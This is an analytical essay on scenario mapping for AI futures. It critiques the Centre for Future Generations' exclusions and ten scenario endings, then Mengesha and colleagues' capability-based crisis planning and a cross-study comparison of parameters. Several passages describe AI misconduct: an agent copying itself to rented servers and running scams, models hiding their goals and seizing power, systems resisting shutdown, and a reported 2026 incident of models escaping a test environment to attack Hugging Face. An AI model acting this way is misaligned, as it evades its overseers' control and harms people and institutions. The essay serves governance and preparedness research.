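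A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training runs grow. When CFG set this one, it was about twice the 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations that CFG assumed for the largest training run of 2024, xAI's Grok 3. In CFG's fastest scenario, the leading models of 2028 have used over 10²⁹ operations. An open model just above the threshold would then count as "powerful" despite having used about a hundredth as many. GO-Science's relative scale avoids this problem, but readers can't compare its scores between editions.

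### How 512 becomes 210

Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹ = 512 configurations. CFG discarded those that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and looked for them among pairs and triples of values. The table applies its four exclusions in order:

| Excluded combination | CFG's reason | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| no automated research, no scalable alignment | alignment matters less if AI stays less capable | 128 | 384 |
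| clear front-runner, narrow US lead, no agreement | both leads cannot be true at once | 48 | 336 |
| powerful open weights, no guardrails | futures with misuse are more relevant to policy | 84 | 252 |
| US–China rivalry, no automated research | governments would not race without rapid gains in capability | 42 | 210 |

The total is easy to check because the parameters fall into four groups that don't share an exclusion:

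- No exclusion mentions useful agents, so both values remain.
- Automated research, alignment and rivalry have eight combinations. If research is automated, the other two can take any values, which gives four. If it isn't, alignment has to be solved and there can be no rivalry, which gives one more, for a total of five.
- The front-runner, the US lead and the agreement also have eight combinations, of which seven remain.
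- Open weights and guardrails have four, of which three remain.

Multiplying these gives 2 × 5 × 7 × 3 = 210. That is 41 per cent of the original number, the same share as in the UK's 2023 check, which left 13 of 32 configurations.

The exclusions change the map's composition as well as its size. Half of the 512 possible configurations have automated research, but 168 of the 210 that remain do, or four in five. This imbalance arises because two of the four exclusions apply only to futures without automated research, not because anyone judged futures with it to be four times as likely.

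### Slow progress and solved alignment

CFG explains the alignment exclusion by arguing that AI systems are less likely to become highly capable and agentic if they can't automate research, so misalignment would be less dangerous. This is a judgement about relevance, not a claim that slow progress and unsolved alignment are incompatible. Relevance isn't among Ritchey's three grounds for an exclusion, although it resembles his category of conflict with a norm or purpose.

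Among futures without automated research, the exclusion as coded removes those where alignment is unsolved and keeps those where it is solved. In all the futures it keeps, someone has found a way to align systems too advanced for people to evaluate, even though AI may never become that advanced. It is reasonable not to write separate stories about alignment for futures where it matters little, but keeping the futures where it is unsolved would be less odd.

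CFG could have left alignment blank whenever research isn't automated. Each pair of configurations that differ only in alignment would then merge into one, and the total would still be 210, so the problem isn't visible in the count. It is visible in the published scenarios, where four of the ten endings have neither automated research nor solved alignment, a combination CFG's own rule forbids.

### A US lead with two definitions

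CFG defines the US lead in two opposite ways, so the exclusion about front-runners is less clearly a contradiction than it looks. In the table of parameters, a narrow lead means the United States is less than a year ahead of China, but in the explanation of the exclusion, the same parameter means it is at least a year ahead.

The definition in the explanation gives no reason to exclude the combination of these two values, because an American company that is a year ahead of all its competitors is also a year ahead of the Chinese ones.

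Under the definition in the table, the answer depends on the front-runner's nationality:

- An American front-runner is at least a year ahead of every Chinese developer, so the US lead can't be narrow. This is a true contradiction.
- A Chinese front-runner is ahead of every American developer. The leading American developer is then less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, because it is behind, so both values hold.
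- A European company or an international consortium could be a year ahead of American and Chinese developers that are level with each other. Again, both values hold.

CFG seems to have considered the consortium, because it limited the exclusion to futures without a multilateral agreement. But a Chinese company could get ahead without an agreement, so the rule excludes every future in which China leads by a year and no treaty exists. European and American planners would presumably want to consider those futures. The rule also allows an American front-runner with a narrow US lead if there is an agreement, even though that combination is incoherent with or without a treaty.

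A better version would give the front-runner parameter four values: none, American, Chinese and other. The analyst would then rule out combining an American front-runner with a narrow US lead, or a Chinese front-runner with a US lead of a year or more. Both exclusions follow from the definitions, so the analyst would not need to consider the treaty.

### Open weights with or without misuse

CFG left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. It says such futures aren't unlikely, but it found misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable.

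The coding does the opposite, ruling out open weights in futures where the guardrails fail, which have the most misuse, and allowing them where the guardrails hold. Most likely, someone typed a 0 instead of a 1. Correcting it would again leave three of the four combinations and a total of 210.

Even the corrected version wouldn't match the explanation, because the guardrails parameter covers closed models and biological design tools. Someone can strip the safeguards from an open model even if closed models are well protected. In *Beyond the Binary*, a CFG report from the same month as the scenarios, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that users can bypass an open-weight model's built-in safeguards by retraining it, and that developers can't recall a model after release. To express the exclusion it describes, CFG would have needed a parameter for whether large-scale misuse happens,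 whatever kind of model is used.

This exclusion, made partly to save work, has a larger effect than any of the other three, which are claims about what can happen. Without it, 280 configurations would remain instead of 210. Lifting either of the exclusions that involve automated research would leave 252, and lifting the one about front-runners would leave 240.

The choice also makes the map less useful to a ministry deciding whether to restrict open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues credit these models with enabling research and giving more people access to powerful tools. The ministry needs to see a future in which those benefits arrive without a disaster, since that is what it might give up by restricting the models. GO-Science's 2023 ban on benign scenarios had a similar drawback, but it applied to the whole set of scenarios, whereas CFG's rule singles out one technology.

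### An arms race without automated research

Only the exclusion about rivalry rests mainly on a claim about how the world works. In its background notes, CFG says governments won't take control of AI companies if progress is slow, because they won't feel enough urgency.

That may be right, but governments often compete over what they expect a technology to do. In CFG's own *Arms Race* scenario, for example, the US government starts a secret project with the three leading AI companies in 2026, after one of them shows that its model can find unknown flaws in widely used software. Research speeds up dramatically only in late 2027, once the project is at full capacity. The configuration passes the check because the rivalry and the speedup are both present by the end, but in the story the rivalry begins before the speedup that supposedly makes it possible.

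Part of the threshold for rivalry is also too low to be useful. CFG reports that China had already launched a state-backed AI plan worth about €130 billion, many times the $10 billion in the definition. A "yes" therefore depends mostly on whether the spending is meant to gain a decisive advantage over a rival, which outsiders would find hard to judge. On this evidence, the pair deserves Ritchey's middle mark, possible but doubtful.

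### An exclusion that CFG missed

The rules allow automated research in a world without economically useful agents. To qualify as automating research, AI agents must be able to triple the speed of the whole process, including writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. Agents that can do this seem unlikely to fail at office tasks with six steps. A system trained only for AI research might fail at them, but people who can build one could probably build a bookkeeping agent too.

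This combination appears in 84 of the 210 configurations, so excluding it would leave 126. The case for excluding it is stronger than for any of the four exclusions on CFG's list, except where the front-runner is American. CFG may have dropped these 84 when it grouped the configurations, but it didn't say so.

None of this would have come to light if CFG had published only a total.

### From 210 to ten

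CFG then sorted the remaining configurations into about ten groups by starting with the situations it considered essential for policymakers and looking for the configurations that fitted each one. In its worked example, AI research is automated, the US lead is narrow, there is no treaty, and tension between the United States and China threatens to turn into conflict. The methodology page has a placeholder, "(parameters = …)", where the exact settings should be.

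Of the 210 configurations, 24 meet those three conditions, or 12 if the two governments must also be in an open race. The 12 differ in whether useful agents exist, whether alignment is solved, and the state of open weights and guardrails. CFG asked whether each difference would change the decisions a policymaker faces. If it wouldn't, no separate scenario was needed.

This is a sensible question, but CFG published neither the answers nor a list of which configurations went into which group. The four exclusions cut the map by a factor of about 2.4. The grouping, which readers can't repeat, then cut it by a factor of 21. CFG says that it had no fixed number of scenarios in mind, but also that it wanted at most ten to avoid overwhelming its readers.

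### What the experts changed

CFG borrowed from the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives its views over several rounds, to get outside criticism. It invited people from universities, civil society and government, and excluded anyone directly affiliated with industry. CFG says the group had 20 members and names 18 people, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, Jeff Alstott of RAND and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought.

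The experts received the first drafts in September 2024 and discussed them in November. Some sent further comments until April 2025. CFG hoped they would point out plausible futures that it had missed. But the drafts were already written as stories, and CFG doesn't report asking the experts to judge the pairs of values. An expert on Chinese AI might have questioned the exclusion that removed a Chinese front-runner, but would have had little reason to notice it from the drafts.

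CFG had assumed that an arms race would end in war. Reviewers suggested that the two powers might settle into a long standoff instead, so CFG wrote both endings. After the Chinese company DeepSeek and others released competitive open-weight models, CFG also revised an ending of its fastest scenario to include more developers in more countries.

### Five scenarios, ten endings

The full stories are in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*. They feature the same invented companies, led by the American firm FrontierAI.

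In *Plateau*, developers run short of good training data and investors lose patience. FrontierAI stakes everything on one huge training run. In the ending *A Bright Winter*, the run disappoints, share prices collapse and AI becomes an ordinary tool. In *Decentralised Mayhem*, the run succeeds, and an open-weight competitor matches the result four months later. A research group then removes the open model's guardrails, and hackers use it to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments.

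In *Big AI*, the agents of five American companies become indispensable, while export controls keep China more than a year behind. In *The Agent Economy*, Europe has a competitive developer of its own, and open agents give people an alternative. In *Silicon Blackmail*, Washington stops cloud providers from hosting the training of large open-weight models. The companies then threaten to leave Europe unless it relaxes its rules, and they begin to leave.

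In *Diplomacy*, a user in 2027 tells an AI agent called Nova to make fast profits. Nova copies itself to rented servers and collects about $140,000 through scams before anyone stops it. Governments respond to the accident with a summit, and the United States and China later restrict the release of advanced models. In *Licensed Utopia*, researchers find a reliable way to prevent AI systems from scheming, and dozens of countries sign a treaty that licenses developers. In *Unstable Pause*, alignment research stalls because few scientists can study the best models. The United States and then China announce pilot programmes that use such models for research.

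In *Arms Race*, China steals FrontierAI's models and later offers a pause on military AI, which Washington rejects because nobody could verify it. China then either invades Taiwan (*Hot War*) or blockades it until a nuclear standoff forces a truce (*Multipolar World*). In *Take-off*, AI systems run nearly all AI research by 2028, and a Chinese company releases superintelligent models that anyone can download. These models either help run a prosperous world (*The Cognitive Revolution*) or turn out to have been hiding their real goals and seize power in 2032 (*Loss of Control*).

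CFG didn't publish the parameter values for each ending, but the stories contain enough detail to infer most of them:

| Ending | Automated research | Alignment solved | Powerful open weights | Narrow US lead | US–China rivalry | Multilateral agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Bright Winter | no | no | unclear | likely | no | no |
| Decentralised Mayhem | no | no | yes | likely | no | no |
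| The Agent Economy | no | no | likely | no | no | no |
| Silicon Blackmail | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Licensed Utopia | yes | yes | no | likely | no | yes |
| Unstable Pause | yes | no | no | likely | growing | no |
| Hot War | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Multipolar World | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| The Cognitive Revolution | yes | partly | yes | yes | likely | no |
| Loss of Control | yes | no | yes | yes | likely | no |

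On the other three parameters, useful agents exist in every story except *A Bright Winter*, and no story ends with a clear front-runner. The guardrails parameter is hard to score because the stories rarely give total deaths or damage.

*Hot War* and *Multipolar World* have the same settings on the map, although one describes a war over Taiwan and the other a truce. The truce includes international monitoring but falls far short of a binding agreement among 20 countries. The overlap is understandable because the split between the two scenarios came from the reviewers, not the map. But it leaves planners without a parameter for what tips the crisis toward war or truce.

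The two endings of *Take-off* are more useful for comparison. They share the same history until 2030 and then differ in whether the systems' goals are compatible with human welfare, so any difference in outcome comes from alignment. Even here, the definition of alignment is ambiguous. After seizing power in *Loss of Control*, the AI systems take six weeks to work out how to make a successor share their goals, and a literal-minded reader could count that as solving alignment.

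### The missing front-runner

CFG introduces the scenarios with two broader questions: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor dominates development or several share it. Özcan and colleagues use these questions as the axes of a chart and admit that neither is precisely defined. The question about speed is close to the parameter for automated research. Concentration should correspond to a clear front-runner, but no scenario ends with one.

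None of the five scenarios has a developer at least a year ahead of everyone else, though 90 of the 210 surviving configurations do. *Big AI* comes closest, but it has five leading companies, three of them about level at the start. In *Take-off*, a Chinese competitor responds to FrontierAI's releases within days or months. The 90 configurations include the winner-takes-all future that many people in AI governance worry about. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* (2026) selected its twenty policy options because they do well in all five scenarios, so they have not been tested against that future.

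CFG gives no reason for the omission. The exclusions don't explain it, because they removed only one of the four ways to combine a front-runner with the other two parameters in its group. The cause was probably storytelling, since competition gives a writer more to work with. The updates after DeepSeek's release then pushed the scenarios further towards a world of many developers. That was a reasonable response to the news of early 2025, but it based the choice of futures for the next seven years on a few months of events.

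### Numbers without probabilities

CFG added yearly estimates of two quantities to each scenario, one of which is the size of the largest training run. This size initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in *Plateau*, 3 in *Big AI*, 3.25 in *Diplomacy* and *Arms Race*, and 3.5 in *Take-off*, and the growth then slows in all of them. However, the text of *Take-off* assumes that training compute grows more than fivefold a year. CFG advises readers to compare the scenarios rather than rely on any single figure.

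The other quantity is a score on RE-Bench, a test from the research organisation METR that compares AI systems with human experts on seven machine-learning research tasks. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 1 matches a strong reference solution. CFG took 0.75 as the best result of 2024 and expected the test to stop being informative at around 1.7. The estimates show how far apart the scenarios are, but CFG never says which score corresponds to a threefold speed-up of research, the map's most important threshold, so readers can't use the benchmark to tell when that threshold has been crossed.

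CFG considered giving each scenario a probability but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take all of them seriously. It still concluded from the set that futures without major disruption are unlikely. CFG made a stronger claim in the title of its launch announcement, *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*.

The announcement supports this by noting that every scenario examined contains major change. But CFG chose the scenarios partly because they were thought-provoking, so a quiet future was unlikely to be included. *A Bright Winter* is close to a quiet future, since by 2029 most people in it regard AI as one more tool. CFG's background notes offer better support, because the evidence in them doesn't depend on the scenarios. There, CFG cites strikes by Hollywood writers and evidence that organisations using AI advertise 12 per cent fewer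 jobs outside AI.

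## Separate small maps for different AI crises: a 2026 preparedness study

CFG had to rule out configurations to get from 512 to a manageable number. A government can avoid most of that work by drawing a small map for each kind of crisis it worries about. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) draws four such maps, with eight configurations each, to identify what a government would need to be able to do whichever AI crisis occurred.

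Capability-based planning comes from defence and homeland security. Planners write a varied set of scenarios and look for abilities that many of them require, instead of preparing for the most likely threats. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of pandemic influenza, which topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Planners who prepared for it did not anticipate a disease like COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms. A lopsided set of scenarios also misleads planners. Twelve of the 15 scenarios behind a US government list of target capabilities involved terrorism, which skewed the list. Mengesha and colleagues used morphological maps to spread their own scenarios more evenly.

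### Six parameters, three for each crisis

They defined six parameters with two values each and chose three for each class of crisis:

| Parameter | Values | Loss of control | Power concentration | AI and biology | AI and cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of access or deployment | concentrated or diffuse | yes | | yes | yes |
| Type of harm | tangible or intangible | yes | | | |
| Recursive self-improvement (AI systems build better AI systems, which do the same) | has happened or not | yes | | | |
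| Autonomy in the decisive action | AI acts alone or needs human approval | | yes | | yes |
| Intent | someone aims at the outcome or nobody does | | yes | yes | yes |
| Legitimacy | the actor is authorised to use AI for this purpose or not | | yes | yes | |

A single map with all six parameters, plus the class of crisis as a seventh, would have 4 × 2⁶ = 256 configurations. The four small maps have 32 in total. Each small map has eight configurations but 12 pairs of values, so checking whole configurations is quicker than checking pairs. It also catches conflicts among three values, which a pairwise check can miss.

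Choosing parameters separately for each class also keeps some contradictory configurations off the maps. Disease is a tangible harm, so analysts using the single map would probably rule out all 32 configurations that combine biology with intangible harm. The small biology map doesn't contain these configurations because it leaves out the type of harm.

### The missing scenarios

Four maps with eight combinations each should produce 32 scenarios, and Mengesha and colleagues describe collecting scenarios for every combination. However, they say their full rating matrix covers 28 scenarios, and elsewhere they compare 29 with the UK government's AI 2030 set. They don't provide a complete list or explain why the counts differ.

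The study probably rated 28 scenarios. It reports a share of 0.32, which matches 9 out of 28, whereas no whole number out of 29 or 32 rounds to 0.32. If there are 28 scenarios and each combination has at most one, four combinations are empty.

Mengesha and colleagues report no consistency check and no excluded combinations. Some combinations are certainly hard to fill. On the biology map, for example, "intended, legitimate and diffuse" would need many authorised actors who all deliberately cause an outbreak. But the researchers drew every scenario from published sources, so a combination could be empty because nobody had written about it yet. Planners would want to see those crises, but without a list of excluded combinations they can't tell them from the impossible ones.

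When several scenarios fitted one combination, the team kept the more severe, on a scale running from national through global catastrophic to existential. Excluding milder scenarios suits a study of preparedness, and GO-Science similarly ruled out benign futures in 2023 to serve its purpose. But the results therefore describe what bad crises require, and they could understate the usefulness of a measure that works mainly against small incidents before they grow.

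### From scenarios to capabilities

A capability here is a function applied to a target, such as containing (the function) an AI model (the target). Mengesha and colleagues took their functions from the stages of incident response and from proposals for AI emergencies, and combined them with 11 targets to get a list of 65 capabilities. For each scenario, raters assess each capability on five criteria:

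| Criterion | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for it? | yes or no |
| Deployable | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | yes or no |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How much does it change the outcome? | 1 to 3 |
| Externalities | How much harm does the measure itself do? | 1 to 3 |

A government then chooses a rule for turning the ratings into priorities. The "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability applies, is at least partly effective and does no severe harm. A stricter rule counts only those in which the capability changes the course of the crisis. Another rule selects capabilities that have no substitute in existential scenarios. Because the ratings are never merged into one score, the same matrix works for all these rules.

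In a pilot with 13 of the 65 capabilities, mobilising the responsible institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most rules. Mengesha and colleagues therefore suggest that a government could start on these before settling its attitude to risk. But most of the rules require a capability to be at least partly effective, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Under the rule that requires a decisive effect, mobilising institutions fell to 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems that are already deployed rose to 32%, the highest share.

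### Loss of control, step by step

The loss-of-control map combines concentration, type of harm and recursive self-improvement. Its eight configurations could produce stories like these, which are illustrations and not the team's own scenarios:

| Access and harm | Without recursive self-improvement | With recursive self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated, tangible | a laboratory's unreleased model escapes to rented servers and disrupts hospitals | a laboratory's system builds stronger successors, which resist shutdown and disrupt hospitals |
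| Concentrated, intangible | one company's system steers government decisions towards goals nobody chose | its successors become too complex for officials to check |
| Diffuse, tangible | agents run by many firms react to one another and interrupt the power supply | copies of an open-weight model improve themselves in many places, and some damage infrastructure |
| Diffuse, intangible | widely used assistants distort public debate | self-improving assistants take over decisions faster than institutions can review them |

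Mengesha and colleagues briefly discuss a case like the one in the top left, in which an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud servers. They ask who would detect it, which agency would be in charge, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need to stop the model.

To rate a capability, the rater divides the story into points in time. At each point she asks whether the need has arisen, whether a well-meaning government would know that and agree to act, and whether the action could reach its target. She rates the capability's effects at the earliest point where all three answers are yes. Monitoring may meet all three conditions as soon as the laboratory decides to run a risky model, while containment can't meet them until something has gone wrong.

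Suppose the capability is containing computing power, here by ordering the cloud company to cut off the servers. Its externalities depend on how many other customers lose service. If the government has no legal power to give the order and the copies spread within hours, it won't have time to create that power, so the capability is rated as not deployable without preparation. The preparation needed is a law, passed before the crisis, that lets the government give the order.

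In the pilot, loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities. If a government had a 90 per cent chance of having each of the 12 ready, and the chances were independent, it would have a 28 per cent chance of having them all ready. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a partial set may be worth nothing. That follows if the ratings of necessity are right, but those are the hardest ratings to make because few governments have handled anything similar.

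The 2026 study estimated the gap between what a crisis demands and what a government could improvise at 62 per cent for loss of control, 57 per cent for power concentration, 38 per cent for biology and 36 per cent for cyber. Existing institutions can handle more of the response in biology and cyber.

Existential scenarios required four capabilities that global catastrophic ones did not: containing computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. Mengesha and colleagues treat these four as insurance needed only in the worst cases, but their other results don't support this for deployed systems. The share of scenarios that require containing deployed systems is 0.32, or about nine scenarios. Only seven scenarios were classed as existential, so at least two of the nine must be less severe or have no severity rating. A ministry that expects no existential crisis may therefore still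 need to be able to contain deployed systems.

Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a framework for managing loss-of-control incidents that combines containing and neutralising the system with resilience, meaning infrastructure and institutions that limit the damage. Resilience is important because containment may fail. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND crisis exercise in which participants faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely. They wanted more resilient infrastructure, faster technical analysis and a detailed plan before the crisis.

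### Leaving out a parameter instead of a combination

Small maps need few exclusions partly because the analysts have already omitted three of the parameters on the single large map. Each configuration on a small map corresponds to eight on the large one, one for each combination of values for the omitted parameters. The team wrote at most one scenario for each small-map configuration, and whoever wrote it chose values for those three parameters, deliberately or not.

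For example, the biology map omits autonomy, so every scenario on it might involve an AI system that waits for human approval, and planners couldn't tell from the map. Recursive self-improvement is a parameter only for loss of control, so planners can't systematically compare a cyber crisis before and after AI begins to improve itself. Mengesha and colleagues listed the parameters they chose for each class but didn't explain their choices, whereas CFG gave reasons for its exclusions.

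The most serious omission is speed. Whether a government can improvise a capability depends on how long the crisis lasts, yet none of the six parameters describes this. Two writers could write scenarios for the same cell, one lasting a few hours and the other several months, and the raters could reach opposite verdicts. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which scores AI risks on seven dimensions, lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Mengesha and colleagues preferred scenarios with a clear trigger, which probably favoured sudden ones. Some of the 62 per cent gap may therefore come from the pace of the scenarios.

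Mengesha and colleagues found that capability needs varied as much within a class as between classes, and took this as a sign that the parameters matter more than the class. Speed, severity or inconsistent rating could also explain the variation within a class. A complete map of eight scenarios would allow a better test. Four scenarios have recursive self-improvement and four don't, with the other two parameters balanced across the groups, so comparing the groups would show roughly what self-improvement changes. Mengesha and colleagues don't report that comparison, and any empty combinations would unbalance it.

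### Crises that cross the boundaries

Separate maps also assume that a government knows which kind of crisis it is in. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of the test environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident belongs on both the cyber map and the loss-of-control map. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the event mainly as a security problem, and only later as models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

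Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution in advance for each class of crisis. In a case like this, the cyber agency would probably take charge and might have to hand control to another institution halfway through. Participants in the RAND exercise had a similar problem. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. A government could reduce the problem by putting one institution in charge of every AI crisis until its cause is clear.

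Crises can also set each other off or happen at the same time. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws on a review of the UK's national risk assessment, recommends considering a range of scenarios but warns that assessing risks in isolation can hide the links between them. The small maps cover a range of scenarios better than they show those links. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise argue that analysts can infer little about overall risk from blocking one route to catastrophe until they have looked at alternative routes and shared weaknesses.

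The rating matrix cannot represent two crises competing for the same people. Mobilised institutions rank so high because almost every scenario calls for them, but two simultaneous crises would also overstretch this capability first. Pairing each scenario with every scenario from another class would give 6 × 8 × 8 = 384 combinations. A large map with a yes-or-no parameter for each class could represent such overlaps, but it would need exclusions that small maps don't need.

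The small maps are still better for planning a first response. An official can work out who would shut down a server without knowing the state of the world economy, but she needs a larger map to judge how often such crises might coincide or whether other governments would help.

### The limits of the pilot

Even a few scenarios require a lot of work. The full matrix would have 65 × 28 = 1,820 cells, each with up to five ratings. The pilot covered a fifth of them, with at most two ratings per capability. The team worked unpaid for eight hours a week over 12 weeks, in a fellowship run by Arcadia Impact. Mengesha and colleagues call expert time the main bottleneck. They also tried language models as raters, but say these must first be validated against expert judgement.

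Mengesha and his four co-authors acknowledge that the ratings reflect what the raters already believed, especially where no government has ever acted. Coordination ranked highest, and Mengesha had argued before the pilot, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), that AI policy neglects it. His co-authors did the rating, which reduces the risk of bias, but he had designed the method. An outside panel would be a better test.

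Mengesha and colleagues gave every scenario equal weight to avoid relying on predictions. As they point out, the mix of scenarios in the library then acts as a hidden weighting. If all four missing scenarios came from one class, that class would have 4 of 28, or 14 per cent, instead of a quarter. A finance ministry could use the coarse ratings to rank capabilities, but not to work out how to divide a budget between them.

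To test whether its scenarios fit the government's view of the future, the study compared them with GO-Science's 2026 set of five futures. Every crisis could occur in at least two of the five, sometimes in a weaker form, but only about 14 per cent fitted *Slow Burn*. On this basis the study calls the resulting needs "no-regret", but that is too strong, because a crisis that fits two futures may be impossible in the other three.

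The method identifies what a government needs, not what it has or when it should invest. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) offers a starting point for measuring what governments have. Its criteria include whether an emergency plan covers AI and whether officials have rehearsed an AI scenario since 2024. Mengesha and colleagues suggest the UK could add AI scenarios to its National Capabilities Assessment, an internal review of how ready the government is for emergencies. According to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), the latest assessment covered 23 response capabilities and tested them against reasonable worst cases. The government is also reviewing its national risk assessment so that it considers several scenarios for a risk, with changes due from 2027.

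## Which parameters the maps choose

Everyone who maps AI futures has to choose which parameters to leave out. Mengesha and colleagues left some out to keep their maps small, and they accept that another team would have drawn a different set of futures.

AI governance researchers call the candidates "strategic parameters". *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (Matthijs Maas, Institute for Law & AI, 2023) defines these as features of the world that "significantly determine the strategic nature of the advanced AI ...". They affect which policies are necessary, feasible or useful, so people who disagree about them often disagree about policy. Maas's technical parameters include timelines and whether alignment is feasible. His deployment parameters describe who develops advanced AI, and his governance parameters describe how well laws, treaties and other instruments would work.

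Katzke adopted the term in his post for Convergence Analysis and added that no set of parameters is right for every purpose. Hua and Belfield, for example, had little need for an alignment parameter, because a cartel is illegal whether or not the software behind it pursues its developer's goals.

### Eight studies side by side

*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021), the earliest study compared here, drew its variables from existing scenarios. It compared seven well-known accounts of how AI systems with undesirable goals might come to make the most important decisions about the future, and found that three variables were enough to tell them apart: whether capabilities jump suddenly, whether one AI system takes over or many do, and what went wrong with alignment.

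In the table, "own" means a study has at least one separate parameter for the feature, and "part" means a broader or neighbouring parameter covers some of it. "Policy" means the study evaluates the feature as a choice, "fixed" means the feature is the same in every scenario, and "dropped" means the mapmakers considered it and took it out.

| Parameter | Clarke and Martin | Kilian and colleagues | Hua and Belfield | GO-Science 2023 | *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* | Centre for Future Generations | GO-Science 2026 | Mengesha and colleagues |
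|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | fixed | own | own | own | no | own | own | part |
| Takeoff speed | own | own | own | part | part | dropped | part | no |
| Timeline | no | own | no | fixed | own | no | fixed | no |
| Number of leading actors | part | own | own | part | policy | own | part | part |
| Openness of weights | no | part | no | part | no | own | part | part |
| Alignment | own | own | no | own | own | own | part | part |
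| Misuse | no | part | no | part | no | own | part | part |
| State rivalry | part | own | part | part | no | own | part | no |
| Governance | no | own | policy | own | policy | own | own | policy |
| Adoption | no | no | no | own | no | dropped | own | no |
| Jobs | no | no | no | part | no | dropped | own | no |

The number of leading actors is the only parameter that all eight studies include, but its definition varies. Hua and Belfield count companies or states with comparable AI, while CFG records whether any developer is at least a year ahead. Clarke and Martin count the AI systems that take over. If thousands of independent agents running a dominant company's model seized power together, CFG would record one front-runner, but Clarke and Martin would record many actors.

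Five studies give capability and alignment separate parameters, and only Hua and Belfield leave alignment out. But the alignment row mixes two questions. In Kilian and colleagues and the *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, the parameter is how hard alignment is, for example whether current techniques will be enough, while in CFG it is whether anyone has found a method that works. Difficulty is a fact about the technology, but success also depends on how much time and money people put into research. If a map records only success, an easy problem looks the same as a hard one that a huge research programme solved. A government deciding whether to pay for such a programme would want to know which it faces.

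Only the two UK sets include adoption as a parameter, and only the 2026 set has a separate one for jobs. This is probably because GO-Science writes for departments that have to plan for tax revenue and unemployment, while most of the other studies began with catastrophic risk. Only CFG's map gives openness and misuse their own parameters. The other studies that cover them include them in broader parameters, such as access or security, so readers can't see what would happen if either changed alone.

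### Causes and results

A map that includes both a cause and its usual effect will contain many combinations in which the cause occurs without the effect, and someone has to judge whether those make sense. CFG tried to avoid this by dropping "upstream" and "downstream" candidate parameters. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project kept both causes and effects and drew arrows between them.

The MTAIR project built on a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main disagreements about AI risk. David Manheim's post series *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021) presented a first version, and *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) is the summary report. The model starts with analogies and general beliefs about intelligence, then covers the routes by which AI might reach human level, the speed of progress after that, the goals that systems might learn in training,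 the effect of safety research and finally the ways things could go wrong. The software can store a probability for each step.

If each of the model's 26 main parameters had two values and an analyst combined them freely, there would be 2²⁶ configurations, or about 67 million. The arrows between parameters reduce the number of probabilities the analyst has to estimate. An arrow means that information about one parameter changes the estimate for another, often but not always because the first causes the second. If each parameter depended directly on at most three others, the analyst would need at most 26 × 2³ = 208 probabilities to describe the whole network.

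The diagram is a useful check on CFG's decision to drop takeoff speed because it is mainly a cause of misalignment. *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*, one of the project's posts, links takeoff speed to misalignment because people have less time to correct a system that improves quickly. But in the same model, faster growth also widens the gap between the leading project and its rivals, and it probably makes society more dependent on AI.

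One part of the model also shows how the number of leading actors can be a result. The leading project outgrows the rest of the world until it produces more than half of world output. Suppose, using invented figures, that it starts at 0.1 per cent and doubles its output every three months while everyone else's stays constant. It needs about ten doublings, or two and a half years, to pass half. If its lead over the nearest competitor is longer than that, it counts as having taken over in the model. With a lead of only one year, it would have to double its output about every five weeks. On a morphological map, "one leading developer" is a value that can be combined with any takeoff speed unless a consistency check rules out the combination.

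The project treats the advantage this route requires as an upper limit on what a developer would need, since people have often taken over countries by political manipulation without being rich first. It therefore leaves very wide uncertainty about how large a lead would be decisive. CFG considered a similar parameter, whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, but dropped it as downstream, reasoning that superintelligence could probably give its owner a decisive advantage. That may be true, but it is a disputed forecast, and dropping the parameter made it a background assumption. A defence ministry would surely want to compare a future where its deterrent still works with one where it doesn't.

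Dropping a cause creates a different problem, because governments can often intervene on causes. CFG's upstream list includes whether leading AI companies can protect their models and research secrets from thieves. CFG reasoned that poor security matters mainly because models might leak and China might catch up by stealing them, and its map already had parameters for both. But *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares nine visions of how to handle powerful AI and finds better security at developers desirable in almost all of them. CFG's map has no pair of futures that differ only in security, so a reader can't use it to estimate what better security would achieve.

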